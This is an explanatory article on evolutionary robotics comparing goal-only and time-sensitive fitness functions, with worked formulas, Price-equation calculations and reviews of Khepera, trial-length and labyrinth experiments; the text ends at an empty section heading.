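# Rewarding speed or only arrival: how the fitness function shapes evolved robot behaviour

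## What a fitness function scores and where time can enter it

In evolutionary robotics, researchers breed robot controllers instead of writing them by hand. A controller is the program or neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands. They begin with a population of random controllers, let each one drive a robot for a fixed period (the trial), and score the result. They then fill the next generation with slightly altered copies of the best scorers and repeat the process. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, trace the idea to Alan Turing in the 1950s and date the first experiments with autonomous robots to the early 1990s.

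A fitness function turns the events of a trial into a number. When the task is to reach a goal, that number may depend only on whether the robot got there (goal-only fitness), or it may be higher when the robot got there sooner (time-sensitive fitness). The two functions can produce robots that move very differently, because selection acts only on the number.

### One generation, step by step

Mondada and Floreano, in *Evolution of neural control structures*, describe a complete cycle that they ran on a single physical robot at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. Their population held 100 controllers, all neural networks of the same shape. Each controller's chromosome, a string of numbers, held its connection weights and thresholds. For each trial, a computer decoded one chromosome into a network, fed it the robot's sensor readings and used its outputs as the speeds of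 the two wheels. The robot drove for a set time while the computer recorded its fitness. Before the next trial, the robot moved at random for five seconds so that no controller started where the previous one had stopped.

Once all 100 controllers had a score, the genetic algorithm (the procedure that builds the next generation) copied each one in proportion to its rescaled fitness. It paired the copies at random and, in some pairs, swapped matching parts of their chromosomes, a step called crossover. It then mutated the chromosomes by adding small random values to some of the numbers in them. This produced a new population of 100. Mondada and Floreano ran their first experiment for 100 generations, and by about the 50th the best robots were driving straight and avoiding obstacles.

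Other experimenters select by tournament, in which the algorithm draws a few controllers at random and the best of them reproduces. *Neuromorphic Control for 3D Navigation in Minecraft Using Genetic Algorithms* (2026), which evolves networks to steer a bot through an obstacle course, uses a tournament size of 2 + √N/2, rounded, for a population of N. A population of 100 would give tournaments of seven. The selection method matters when comparing fitness functions because a tournament uses only the ranking of the controllers, whereas copying in proportion to fitness also takes into account the size of the gaps between their scores.

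The fitness function reduces a controller's whole trial to one number, which is all the selection step uses. Two controllers with the same number are treated alike, even if one drove cleanly and the other scraped along a wall. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008), a survey that concentrates on work with real robots, notes that the fitness function often limits how good the controllers can become. Scores level off in later generations because the function no longer distinguishes between individuals.

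### The Khepera

Much of the evidence comes from the Khepera, a small robot that Mondada, Franzi and Ienne (1993) introduced in *Mobile Robot Miniaturization*. It is a cylinder 55 mm across and 30 mm high, so researchers could run it on a desk. It has two wheels, each with its own motor, and steers by turning them at different speeds. A cable links it to a workstation and can supply power. This helps because the on-board batteries last about thirty minutes, while testing 100 controllers in each of 100 generations takes 10,000 trials.

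The robot has eight infrared proximity sensors around its body. Each has an emitter and an independent receiver, and the strength of the reflected light is used to estimate how near an object is. The sensors can also measure ambient light. Their range is only about 5 cm, according to Mondada and Floreano, so the robot detects a wall only within roughly one body length.

Six of the robot's sensors are on one side and two on the other. Its body is round and its wheels turn both ways, so mechanically neither side is the front. Yet in the obstacle-avoidance experiments, the best evolved robots all drove with the six-sensor side leading. Floreano and Keller's explanation is that robots driving the other way ran into corners more often and so left fewer copies. The fitness function had no term for direction, but its term for closeness to obstacles was enough to produce this preference.

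### Scoring what a robot achieves or how it acts

Nelson and colleagues sort fitness functions into seven classes by how much the designer must already know about the solution. Training-data functions, which score a controller by its match to known correct outputs, require the most knowledge. Aggregate functions require the least and score only what the robot accomplished, not how. For a robot that carries objects to a nest, an aggregate function would count the objects in the nest at the end of the trial.

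A behavioural function scores how the robot acts. For example, a designer who wants a robot to avoid obstacles might reward it for turning when its front sensors detect something close by. Nelson and colleagues point out that such robots are evolving to turn when their front sensors respond, rather than to avoid objects as such, though the designer believes the result will be the same. Tailored functions combine behavioural and aggregate terms. In phototaxis, the task of finding and approaching a light, a reward for reaching the light by any means is an aggregate term. Adding a reward for the time the robot spends pointing towards the light makes the function tailored. A designer who adds this reward is assuming that the surroundings allow the robot to reach the light by facing it, which may be a poor method in a complicated arena.

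With an aggregate function, every controller in the random first generation may score zero on a hard task because none succeeds even once. Selection then has no basis for choosing among them. This well-known weakness, called the bootstrap problem, helps explain why behavioural and tailored functions together made up by far the largest group in the survey.

Goal-only fitness is plainly aggregate. A score for the moment of arrival is, I would say, aggregate too

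A term that scores time to arrival measures the outcome, not what the wheels or sensors do. A speed term is behavioural, because it rewards fast movement whether or not that movement leads anywhere. The two terms belong to different classes and select for different things, although either could be described as rewarding the robot for being quick.

Floreano and Urzelai, in *Evolutionary Robots with On-line Self-Organization and Behavioral Fitness*, describe fitness functions by three dimensions instead of by classes. One runs from functional to behavioural. A functional score measures how the controller works, such as the oscillation frequency of a walking robot's leg controller, and a behavioural score measures effects, such as the distance the robot covers. (Their "behavioural" is closer to the aggregate terms of Nelson and colleagues than to the behavioural ones.) Another runs from external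 to internal, depending on whether the robot itself can measure the quantities in the score. *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* gives the classic maze-navigation score as the standard example. It used only proximity sensors and wheel encoders because the robot could not measure its absolute position. Arrival time can also be internal if the robot has a clock and a sensor that recognises the goal. The third dimension runs from implicit to explicit, and functions with more components are generally more explicit. Adding time to a goal-only score moves it slightly towards the explicit end, where the designer has to decide how to weight the components.

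### Why a reward for early arrival is a goal refiner

Doncieux and Mouret (2014), in *Beyond black-box optimization*, divide the methods that shape selection into goal refiners and process helpers. *From Evolutionary Robotics to Developmental Robotics* (Doncieux, 2014) explains that fitness both defines the goal and guides the search. It defines a goal refiner as a method that changes the optimum of the fitness function by adding requirements, and a process helper as one that aims to make the search more efficient without changing the optimum. Rewarding controllers for behaving unlike the rest of the population, so that evolution does not settle too early on one kind of behaviour, is a process helper. Adding noise to a simulator so that the evolved controllers will also work on a real robot is a goal refiner, because the noise penalises controllers that might perform better but tolerate disturbance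 less well (Doncieux, Bredeche, Mouret and colleagues, 2015, *Evolutionary robotics*).

A goal-only score might give 1 to any robot that arrives within the time limit and 0 to the rest. Every controller that arrives then gets the maximum score, whether it takes 15 seconds or 50. If the score also includes a bonus that grows as arrival gets earlier, only the fastest controllers reach the new maximum. The bonus is a goal refiner because it adds a requirement that changes which controllers are best.

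A bonus for early arrival changes the goal only mildly. Even the latest arrival still outscores a robot that never arrives, so the best controllers under the bonus are a subset of those that were best without it. The bonus does not help with the bootstrap problem, since a population in which no robot arrives scores zero with or without it. A term for closeness to the goal at the end of the trial does help, because it gives early generations a fitness gradient to follow. It also leaves the optimum unchanged, since a robot that reaches the goal and stays there is at distance zero however long it took.

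### Five places for time in a score

Let T be the length of the trial and t the moment of arrival, both in seconds.

The simplest place is a deadline:

F = 1 if t ≤ T, otherwise 0

Every trial has to end, so even goal-only fitness contains a deadline, though the designer may not have chosen it with speed in mind. *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments* (2024) used 60-second trials to keep computing time within practical limits. Its robots had to reach as many targets as possible in a given order, so the deadline rewarded speed, because a faster robot could reach more targets. The score also subtracted a tenth of the path length, which penalised detours but not time spent standing still.

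A bonus for early arrival grades the robots that beat the deadline:

F = 1 + (T − t)/T if the robot arrives, otherwise 0

The score ranges from 1 for arrival at the time limit to almost 2 for immediate arrival. The fitness function in *NEAT-NC* (2026), a method for evolving robot path planners, includes a term of this form, λg + λs(Tmax − tg), where λg is the base reward for success, λs the weight on speed of arrival, Tmax the time limit and tg the arrival time. Setting λg to 1 and λs to 1/Tmax gives the formula above. The function also has terms for displacement, smoothness, collisions and sight of the goal.

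The time bonus can also be nonlinear. In a predator-and-prey experiment that Floreano and Keller describe, the predator's fitness was inversely proportional to the time it took to catch the prey, so cutting a chase from 10 seconds to 5 doubles the score, while cutting one from 60 seconds to 55 raises it by about 9 per cent. Under the linear bonus with T = 60, saving five seconds always adds 0.083. *Neuromorphic Control for 3D Navigation in Minecraft Using Genetic Algorithms* gives an extra reward only for a new record, so the reward for a given arrival time depends on what earlier bots have done.

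A cost per step takes a small amount c off the score for each of the n time steps the trial lasts:

F = R − c·n

where R is the reward for reaching the goal. *Near-Driven Autonomous Rover Navigation in Complex Environments* (2025) includes a slight penalty of this kind. If the trial ends on arrival, the cost puts successful robots in the same order as the linear bonus does.

A cumulative score adds up what the robot earns at every step. The plainest version is the share of the trial that it spends at the goal:

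F = (steps at the goal) / (all steps in the trial)

Floreano and Urzelai scored a Khepera in this way over 500 steps of 100 milliseconds each. The robot earned a point for each step it spent on a grey area under a lamp while the lamp was on, but it first had to switch the lamp on by driving over a black area at the other end of the arena. The score has no term for arrival time, but the robot earns no points until it arrives. For a robot that arrives at t and stays, the share equals (T − t)/T, which is the bonus part of the previous formula. The share and the bonus differ only when a robot arrives and then leaves.

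Last comes the speed term, for instance the average of the robot's speed v as a fraction of its maximum:

F = mean of v/vmax over the trial

A speed term refers to no goal. The score that Mondada and Floreano used for obstacle avoidance multiplies speed by measures of straightness and clearance from walls. *On the Generalization Capability of Evolved Counter-propagation Neuro-controllers for Robot Navigation* (2020) uses the same type of function, describes it as aiming at fast and straight motion "without any specific destination", and reserves the word "navigation" for a separate score based on reaching targets. Designers sometimes combine a speed term with an arrival-time term. *Evolving Neural Controllers for Xpilot-AI Racing Using Neuroevolution of Augmenting Topologies* (2025) puts completion of the course first, then adds a term for lap time and a bonus for raw speed, which is capped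 at 50 points so that it cannot dominate.

### Four invented robots

A constructed example shows how much depends on the choice. None of its figures come from an experiment. Four robots each get a trial of T = 60 s:

- Robot A drives at 80 per cent of full speed, reaches the goal after 15 s without touching anything, and stays there.
- Robot B averages 50 per cent of full speed, hits the walls six times, reaches the goal after 50 s, and stays there.
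- Robot C drives at 60 per cent of full speed for 10 s, runs into a wall near the goal, and remains stuck against it.
- Robot D circles at full speed for the whole minute and never arrives.

| Robot | Goal-only | Time bonus, 1 + (T − t)/T | Share of time at goal | Mean speed over the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
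| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ranking | A = B, then C = D | A, B, then C = D | A, B, then C = D | D, B, A, C |

Under goal-only fitness A and B tie, so chance decides which of them leaves more copies. Both time-sensitive scores rank A above B, but by different margins, and the effect of the margin depends on the selection method. If copies are in direct proportion to fitness, the time bonus gives A 60 per cent of the next generation and B 40 per cent, while the share of time at the goal gives A 82 per cent and B 18 per cent. The two scores differ only in the constant 1 that the time bonus includes for arriving. This constant would not matter in tournament selection, which uses only the order of the scores.

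The speed score changes the ranking. D comes first although it fails at the task, and A drops behind B because A arrived early and its 45 seconds of standing at the goal count as time not moving. C's place depends on how the designer measures speed. The table uses movement over the ground. If the designer measures wheel rotation instead, and C's wheels keep slipping against the wall at 60 per cent of full speed, C scores 0.60 and overtakes both robots that reached the goal.

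C and D both score zero in the first three columns, although C ended up much nearer the goal. A closeness term would separate them. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) measures closeness as the straight-line distance to the goal at the end of the run, but warns that this ignores the walls of a maze and can mislead where there are dead ends. If the wall blocking C lies between it and the goal, C may be close in a straight line but still have most of the route left to travel.

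Limiting the length of the trial can partly replace a bonus. With a limit of 30 s, B fails, so even the goal-only score ranks A above B. With a limit of 10 s, all four robots score zero and the bootstrap problem returns.

The table does not record B's six collisions. Their only effect was the time B lost getting free, so a robot that hit the walls six times and still arrived after 15 s would match A in the first three columns.

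## Why slow and clumsy routes survive when only arrival counts

In the invented example, goal-only fitness gave robot B the same score as the faster and cleaner robot A. When a goal-only score works well, almost the whole population ends up tied in this way. Controllers that reach the goal leave more copies, so they spread until almost every controller scores 1. After that, controllers that take a detour leave as many copies, on average, as those that take a direct route, so slow or clumsy behaviour inherited from the first successful controllers can persist.

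The best score levels off at this point, but the controllers keep mutating, and any trait the score doesn't measure, including arrival time, can keep changing.

### Arrival time in the Price equation

The population geneticist George Price derived an equation that splits the change in a trait's average, from one generation to the next, into a part due to selection and a part due to differences between parents and offspring. Take a population in which every controller arrives and leaves copies in proportion to its fitness F. For arrival time t the equation is

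Δt̄ = Cov(F, t)/F̄ + E(F·δ)/F̄

Here t̄ and F̄ are the population means of t and F, Δt̄ is the change in mean arrival time, and E is an average over all controllers. The term δ is how much later a controller's offspring arrive, on average, than the controller itself. The covariance Cov(F, t) is negative when quicker controllers tend to score higher and positive when slower ones do.

If every controller scores 1, no score differs from the mean, so the covariance is zero however much the arrival times vary. Only the mutation part remains, and it equals the unweighted average of δ.

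Suppose four controllers arrive after 15, 25, 35 and 45 seconds of a 60-second trial. Their mean arrival time is 30 s and the variance is 125 s². Under the time bonus 1 + (T − t)/T, the covariance between fitness and arrival time is the variance divided by −60, or about −2.1. Dividing this by the mean fitness of 1.5 shows that selection lowers the mean arrival time by 1.4 s in one generation. If the score is the share of time spent at the goal, the covariance is the same but mean fitness is only 0.5, so the drop is 4.2 s. Under goal-only fitness, all four score the same and selection leaves the mean unchanged. If mutation makes offspring half a second slower on average, the goal-only population slows by half a second while the other two still get faster.

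The variance in this calculation also explains why a time-sensitive score has less effect as the controllers become more alike. Halving the spread of arrival times cuts the selection part to about a quarter.

### Drift, and why it may favour longer routes

Controllers with equal scores have the same expected number of copies, but by luck some leave three and others none. In a population of 100 whose arrival times have a standard deviation of 10 s, this luck alone shifts the mean by about 1 s per generation in either direction, a process called neutral drift. If mutation maintains the spread, the shifts add up to a net change of roughly 10 s over 100 generations. Without mutation, drift would eventually remove all variety, leaving a population descended from a single controller, whose route might be good or poor.

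Drift doesn't favour faster or slower routes, but mutation can. When the robots in a population already take almost the shortest route, nearly every mutation that still gets them to the goal makes the trip longer. When they take a long detour, many small mutations shorten the trip. I therefore expect populations selected only for arrival to settle at trip times well above the minimum, but not to keep getting slower indefinitely.

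In genetic programming, which evolves computer programs, researchers call growth in program size without a significant gain in fitness "bloat". *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (2013) lists several theories of bloat. One theory is that there are many more long ways than short ways to write the same program, so a population drifts towards the long ones. Robots rewarded only for arrival could drift towards long routes for the same reason.

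*Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) tracked program size long after fitness levelled off. The programs kept growing after one of them had reached the maximum score, and even after the whole population had. Later their average size fell as well as rose, though this was "not a simple random walk". One possible reason is that smaller programs with the maximum score had more offspring that still worked, but the study found no hard evidence for this.

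Drift towards longer programs may not be the whole explanation. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) reviews work by Tackett, who found that programs grew in proportion to the selection pressure and did not bloat when selection ignored fitness. Even when all the robots in a population reach the goal, some selection continues, because mutation breaks some of their offspring and the broken ones fail. If a wide loop around an obstacle tolerates more mutation than a close pass does, wide loops could spread even though both routes score 1. The parallel with program growth is limited, because a program can grow by gaining code that does nothing, whereas a longer drive takes time and may bring the robot up against more walls.

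*Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) describes a simple way to break ties called lexicographic parsimony pressure, which prefers the smaller of two programs only when their fitness is equal. The robotic equivalent would compare controllers on arrival first and use arrival time only to break ties. In a tournament with one trial per controller, this gives the same ranking as the time bonus.

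### Tolerated detours and rewarded detours

A score that does not penalise a detour is different from one that rewards it. In the Price equation, the covariance between fitness and arrival time is zero in the first case and positive in the second. An experimenter could tell them apart by adding a few direct controllers to a population that takes the detour and repeating the run many times. On average, the direct controllers' share will stay the same if the detour has no effect on the score and shrink if the detour is rewarded.

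Goal-only fitness can reward a detour when the longer route is more reliable. Suppose that controllers that swing wide of a corner take 30 s and arrive in 98 per cent of trials, while those that cut close take 20 s and arrive in 90 per cent. Their average scores over many trials are 0.98 and 0.90, so the slower controllers leave about 9 per cent more copies and will tend to take over. This is a good result if the designer wants the robot to arrive as often as possible.

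The time bonus narrowly reverses the order. With a 60-second limit, the wide route averages 0.98 × 1.5 = 1.47 and the close route 0.90 × 1.67 = 1.50. Saving ten seconds slightly outweighs an 8-percentage-point loss in reliability, and a designer might not notice having made that trade-off.

### How much pressure a deadline restores

The time limit in a goal-only score puts some pressure on slow robots. Suppose the limit is 60 s and a controller's arrival times are normally distributed across trials with a standard deviation of 5 s. A controller that averages 20 s almost always arrives in time. One that averages 40 s is four standard deviations below the limit and fails about once in 30,000 trials, too rarely for any realistic experiment to distinguish it from the first. A controller that averages 55 s is only one standard deviation below the limit and succeeds about 84 per cent of the time.

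The Price equation turns these success rates into a rate of change. The last column of the table assumes that the controllers' average arrival times are normally distributed around the population mean, with a standard deviation of 3 s.

| Mean arrival time | Success rate of a controller with this mean | Change due to selection in a population with this mean |
|---|---|---|
| 20 s | almost 100% | almost 0 |
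| 40 s | 99.997% | −0.002 s per generation |
| 45 s | 99.87% | −0.02 s |
| 50 s | 97.7% | −0.15 s |
| 55 s | 84.1% | −0.53 s |

Selection for speed is negligible until the population's mean arrival time nears the time limit, then rises steeply. If mutation adds 0.15 s to the mean per generation, selection and mutation balance at about 50 s, and the population stays there even though a 20-second route may exist. A deadline therefore removes the slowest controllers but does little to improve the rest.

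The time limit sets the point where the pressure for speed begins. With a limit of 30 s, the controller that averages 20 s succeeds in 97.7 per cent of trials and the one that averages 40 s in 2.3 per cent. But a limit that is too tight brings back the bootstrap problem, as it did for the four invented robots.

### When clumsiness leads to failure

Wall contacts can also lower a goal-only score if they sometimes trap the robot. Suppose each contact has a 5 per cent chance of causing a stall that lasts until the trial ends. A route with one contact then succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and a route with six contacts succeeds 74 per cent of the time. Selection will favour the route with fewer contacts even though the score has no collision penalty.

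This pressure depends on variation between trials. In a simulator with no noise and a single starting position, a controller drives the same route every time. If the robot gets through its six wall contacts without being trapped in one trial, it will do so in every trial and score a perfect 1. Sensor noise, uneven wheels and new starting positions change the angle and speed of each contact, so a robot that habitually scrapes along walls will eventually get stuck in a corner.

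Carvalho and Nolfi (2022) argue that robots need to evolve under such variation to work in natural surroundings or move successfully from simulation to hardware. Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi (2017), in *Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions*, report that controllers became even more robust when conditions also changed between generations. The best results came from moderate variation, in which the environment stayed fixed for a number of generations before changing.

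The drawback of variation is that it makes the score partly a matter of luck. If the chance of getting trapped is 0.5 per cent per contact instead of 5, the six-contact route succeeds in 97 per cent of trials. Over six trials it gets a perfect score 83 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the one-contact route, so the two will usually tie.

*The value of information and the emergence of communication in evolved e-puck robots* (2026) evolved controllers for pairs of e-pucks, another small two-wheeled robot. It picked the best controller of each generation on only six trials, which biases that controller's estimated fitness upwards because lucky scores help a controller get picked. The experimenters therefore gave the best controllers of the last ten generations 12 new trials each, then tested the one with the highest average in 100 more. This measures the final controller more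 fairly, but it does not change the scores that guided evolution.

Noise and varied starts select for reliability, not speed. They favour a robot that creeps towards the goal without touching anything as much as a quick, clean one, provided it reaches the goal before the deadline. A robot that stalls still loses no fitness if it recovers in time to arrive.

### What happened when researchers changed the trial length

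Rosa, Homem, Nolfi and Carvalho (2022) found that trial length could drastically change both the speed and the outcome of evolution in simulated walking and jumping robots, which matters if trials are shortened, as the deadline calculation might suggest. Rosa, Marzarotto and Carvalho, in *O impacto da duração do episódio de avaliação na robótica evolutiva*, then looked at how the robots from those experiments moved.

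The robots were the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2D and the four-legged Ant. None had a goal to reach. Their score was forward progress plus a bonus for each time step they stayed upright, minus penalties for electricity use, joints at their limits and foot collisions. Each condition had ten runs, and each final controller had 1,000 test trials of 1,000 time steps. The table gives the mean scores. Where the shorter trial length differed between robots, it is given in brackets, in time steps.

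| Trial length during evolution | Hopper | Walker2D | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps throughout | 1,014 ± 4 | 903 ± 51 | 1,456 ± 606 |
| Shorter throughout | 1,013 ± 621 (500) | 1,086 ± 601 (200) | 2,130 ± 522 (500) |
| Short for half the run, then 1,000 | 1,935 ± 642 (100) | 1,339 ± 602 (100) | 2,652 ± 141 (200) |
| 100 steps, rising in stages to 1,000 | 2,443 ± 196 | 1,426 ± 649 | 2,578 ± 141 |
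| 1,000 steps, no bonus for staying upright | 1,839 ± 276 | 940 ± 469 | 1,340 ± 236 |

With 1,000-step trials, most Hoppers evolved to stand still. Their mean score of 1,014 is close to the 1,000 points a Hopper could earn just by standing. A Hopper that tried to jump and fell early would lose most of those points. In a 100-step trial, standing earned at most 100 points, so a jump was worth the risk even if the robot fell afterwards. When the trials grew longer in stages, all ten Hoppers evolved to jump continuously.

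In these experiments, stalling earned a higher score, and the reward grew with the length of the trial. Goal-only fitness gives no bonus for stalling, so a longer trial only gives slow robots more time to arrive. The experiments are therefore evidence that trial length changes the balance between the parts of a score, but they don't test the deadline calculation.

The evidence is strongest for the Hopper. The Walker2D scores vary so much between runs that, with ten runs per condition, some of the differences may be due to chance. The scores also don't match how well the robots walked. Rosa and colleagues classified each controller by watching five trials. Most of the Walkers evolved with 200-step trials walked properly. Most of those evolved with gradually longer trials did not, but they had the higher mean score because they avoided falling.

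Trial length is also a problem for robots that evolve while they work, because each controller has to run the robot during its test. Short tests let the robot try more controllers per hour but leave each one less time to recover from a bad start. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (2017), a review of evolution that takes place on the robots themselves, points out that a controller may score unfairly low because it took over in a difficult position. One remedy is to test promising controllers again.

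Atta-ul-Qayyum, Nedev and Haasdijk (2014), in *Controlling maximum evaluation duration in on-line and on-board evolutionary robotics*, let the robot adjust the length of the tests as it went along. One of their methods chose a length at random from ranges that had looked promising. The other, H-Rule, adjusted the length by rules of thumb. H-Rule performed steadily across different tasks, and they consider it a workable alternative to finding the best length in advance. However, they were aiming for good task performance rather than direct routes.

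### When nobody arrives

Controllers also tie in the bootstrap problem, but there they all fail to reach the goal. The mean score is then 0, and the selection part of the Price equation becomes 0/0. If a random controller has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching the goal, a population of 100 random controllers has less than a 10 per cent chance of containing at least one that does.

One way round the problem is to make the task easier at first. The survey by Nelson and colleagues describes a simulated robot that had to find a peg, pick it up and drop it outside the arena. Its score was the time left when it finished, tmax − tfinish. For the first 100 generations the robot started with the peg in its gripper, for the next 400 the peg lay directly in front of it, and for the last 100 the robot started at a random place. The scoring formula stayed the same throughout, and it rewarded speed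 as soon as any robot could finish.

Another way is to change the score once robots begin to succeed. In *Evolution of Complex Autonomous Robot Behaviors using Competitive Fitness*, Nelson, Grant and colleagues evolved neural networks to play Capture the Flag in a maze. Each of two robot teams had a goal object, and the first robot to come within range of the other team's goal won the game. Few random networks can do this, so the researchers used a two-stage "bimodal" score.

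A controller that had not won a game received

F = Fdist − s − m

where Fdist = −α(D − d) if d < D, and 0 otherwise. Here d is the distance travelled by the best robot on the team, D is half the longest dimension of the maze, and α sets the size of the penalty. The term s penalised a team whose robots got stuck, and m penalised commands beyond the range of the motors. The best possible score at this stage was zero, for a team that covered the distance D without either fault.

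Each controller played two games against a randomly chosen opponent from the same population. If it won at least one game, a positive score replaced its first-stage result. Two wins earned 3 points, a win and a draw 1, and a win and a loss 0.5. The better half of the population then produced mutated offspring to replace the worse half, so once half the controllers had positive scores, the first stage no longer affected which ones reproduced.

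A robot that got stuck but freed itself and won was therefore no longer penalised and scored the full 3 points. Speed still mattered, even though the score had no term for it, because a slow robot risked losing to a faster opponent. Opponents also improved over time, which made it harder for the whole population to settle into a tie.

In a run that used the most difficult maze from the start, no controller won both its games before generation 100. After that, the best score fluctuated between the levels for one win and two, while the total number of wins in the population rose for another 200 generations. A plot of the best score alone would not have shown that improvement.

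The researchers then had the best controller from each of four populations play 240 games against a hand-written program. Two won modest majorities, one from a population trained only in the difficult maze and the other from a population that had started in easier mazes. Nelson and colleagues conclude that starting with easier mazes brought no clear advantage, probably because the first stage of the score had already dealt with the bootstrap problem. They did not run the difficult maze without that first stage, so the comparison does not measure how much the stage contributed.

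A later version changed the scoring for the whole population as soon as any controller won a game. Every controller then gained 1.5 points per win and lost 0.5 per draw and 1 per loss. This removed the guidance that controllers without a win had received in the earlier version, where they still competed on distance and on not getting stuck.

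## Experiments that compare fitness functions on the same robot

To test the previous section's argument that slow routes survive when every robot that arrives gets the same score, an experimenter could evolve the same robot under several fitness functions and time its trips separately from the scoring. Several groups have compared fitness functions on one robot, but most wanted to know how much a designer's knowledge of the solution helps evolution. Few recorded arrival time, path length or wall contact.

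### Three scores in three labyrinths

Wales, Wells and Meeden, in *Nature versus Nurture in Evolutionary Computation*, evolved neural networks to drive a simulated Khepera robot through labyrinths. Each labyrinth had a single winding path, unlike a maze, so the robot met a fixed series of bends and obstructions. They compared three fitness functions.

The first, the sensor-state score, multiplied measures of the robot's speed, how straight it drove and how well it kept to the middle of the corridor, then subtracted a penalty for collisions. The robot counted as being in the middle when the infrared readings on its two sides were equal. While Wales and colleagues were designing this score, robots kept evolving simpler, unwanted behaviours that also scored well. The researchers changed the score to rule out each of these behaviours, and they call the final formula ad hoc and unwieldy.

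The second, the motion score, dropped the requirement to stay in the middle. It rewarded fast, straight driving and still subtracted for collisions.

The third, the coverage score, divided the floor into a grid and measured the percentage of cells the robot visited. It had no term for speed, straightness or contact. Wales and colleagues reasoned that a robot would need to move fast, drive straight and avoid obstacles anyway to cover the most ground.

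The labyrinths differed in difficulty. The rectilinear one had corridors of equal width and only right-angle bends, with a straight stretch before and after each bend. The dead-end labyrinth added a blind alley, where the robot had to turn 180 degrees, and some thin projecting walls that were harder to sense. The angle labyrinth had bends of various angles and corridors of uneven width.

Each population held 30 networks and evolved for 300 generations. A trial lasted 300 simulated seconds, long enough for two laps of any labyrinth. Selection used tournaments in which a mutated copy of the winner replaced the loser. Wales and colleagues ran four evolutions for each of the nine combinations of score and training labyrinth, 36 in total. They tested the best network from each evolution four times in each of the three labyrinths, for a total of 432 drives. A drive counted as a success only if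 the robot completed the path in the time allowed.

### How the robots failed

Robots evolved under the sensor-state score seldom completed a labyrinth. Those trained in the rectilinear labyrinth did equally well in all three, but only one of their four networks ever finished a path, so this is weak evidence of a general skill.

The motion score did well only when training took place in the angle labyrinth. Networks trained this way performed strongly in all three labyrinths and could handle the dead end, which they had never met. Wales and colleagues attribute this to the angle labyrinth's varied bends. In a rectilinear labyrinth, a robot can respond to any wall ahead by turning 90 or 180 degrees without checking its sensors. Bends of different angles force it to keep checking them as it turns, and a robot that does so can also turn round in a dead end.

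When robots evolved under the motion score failed, they usually turned around at a bend and drove back. Some that had trained in the rectilinear labyrinth did this at the first or second bend and again at the next wall, so they spent the whole test going back and forth along one straight stretch. The motion score had no term for progress, so driving back along the same corridor could score as much per second as driving on. Robots evolved under either the motion score or the sensor-state score never got stuck on corners or projections.

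The coverage score produced robots that consistently completed the rectilinear labyrinth. In the other two labyrinths, they did little better than the sensor-state robots and most often failed by getting stuck on corners and in angles. Many wove from side to side along the corridors. Some clung to the walls, which slowed them so much that they ran out of time.

These results seem to support the argument about ties. Robots evolved with the two scores that penalized collisions did not get stuck, while those evolved with the coverage score, which had no collision penalty, scraped along walls and jammed in corners. But the coverage score also left out speed and straightness, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the collision penalty. Isolating it would require a fourth score, coverage minus collisions.

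### The grid rewarded weaving

A coverage score also differs from goal-only fitness. It adds up the ground covered throughout the trial, so a robot keeps gaining points until it runs out of new cells, and the highest-scoring path may not be the fastest route to the end.

The robot in the labyrinth study was 60 units across and the grid cells were 30 units wide. Wales and colleagues describe the cells as robot-sized where they define the score, but give the smaller figure where they explain the weaving. The program marked a cell as visited based on the robot's current position. If that means the cell under the robot's centre, then in a hypothetical corridor 120 units wide and 600 long, the robot can reach two rows of cells, because its centre can't come closer than 30 units to either wall. A robot driving straight along one row marks 20 cells. A robot that weaves between the rows can mark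 up to 40, although its path is only slightly longer.

Weaving therefore raised the robot's score, which makes it a rewarded detour in the sense of the previous section. If the cells had been as wide as the corridor, a robot driving straight would have marked every cell, and weaving would have added nothing to the score.

The long trial also made it easier to score well without driving fast. In the invented corridor, a robot that drives straight needs two laps, one along each row, to mark all 40 cells, while a weaving robot needs only one. Since the trial is long enough for two laps, the weaving robot can drive at about half the speed and still get the full score.

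The coverage score penalised a lasting stall heavily, because a robot stuck halfway round a labyrinth loses all the cells it has not yet reached, so neither a reward for stalling nor a tie in scores explains the stalls. Wales and colleagues point to the robots' lack of practice with odd angles and dead ends, which were far rarer than right-angle bends and so had little influence on selection. The coverage score also discouraged large turns, because a robot that doubled back crossed cells it had already visited. The robots therefore tended to avoid such turns, which helped in the rectilinear labyrinth but left them stuck where the way out was not obvious. Further trials gave some evidence that a longer evolution, with a larger population and more complex surroundings, would make the coverage robots more robust.

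Wall-clinging is harder to classify. The slow clingers lost coverage whenever they failed to finish, so clinging hurt them in those trials. In others it may have helped, for instance by keeping the robot from turning round. Wales and colleagues did not measure contact time or lap time, which would be needed to tell whether it did.

When the task is to cover ground, the designer wants the robot to wander. *Evolutionary robotics*, a 2007 course text by Mattias Wahde, describes how Miglino and colleagues evolved Lego robots to explore a square arena 2.6 metres wide, using the fraction of floor squares visited as the fitness measure. They tested each controller from ten random starting points. The best robots visited slightly more than half the squares on average.

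### How far four evolutions can carry a conclusion

Each combination of score, training labyrinth and test labyrinth had 16 test drives, but these came from only four evolutions. Repeated drives with the same network give little evidence of what another evolution would have produced. Among the sensor-state robots, for example, a single lucky network accounted for every success in one group of four.

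Suppose that two scores are equally good, that each is used in four evolutions, and that four of the eight evolutions produce a successful network. The four successes can fall among the eight evolutions in 70 ways, and 34 of these give a split of three to one or more uneven, so a difference that looks large would appear by chance 49 per cent of the time. A split of four to none would appear in only 2 of the 70, or about 3 per cent, but the nine combinations of score and training labyrinth form 36 pairs, and such a split could appear by chance in any of them.

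The evidence on how robots failed is somewhat firmer. None of the 24 networks scored on sensor state or motion got stuck, and the stalls and wall-clinging came from the 12 evolved for coverage. The difference in driving style is therefore unlikely to be an accident of a few evolutionary runs, although these results don't show which part of the scores caused it.

### Scores that reward a stall

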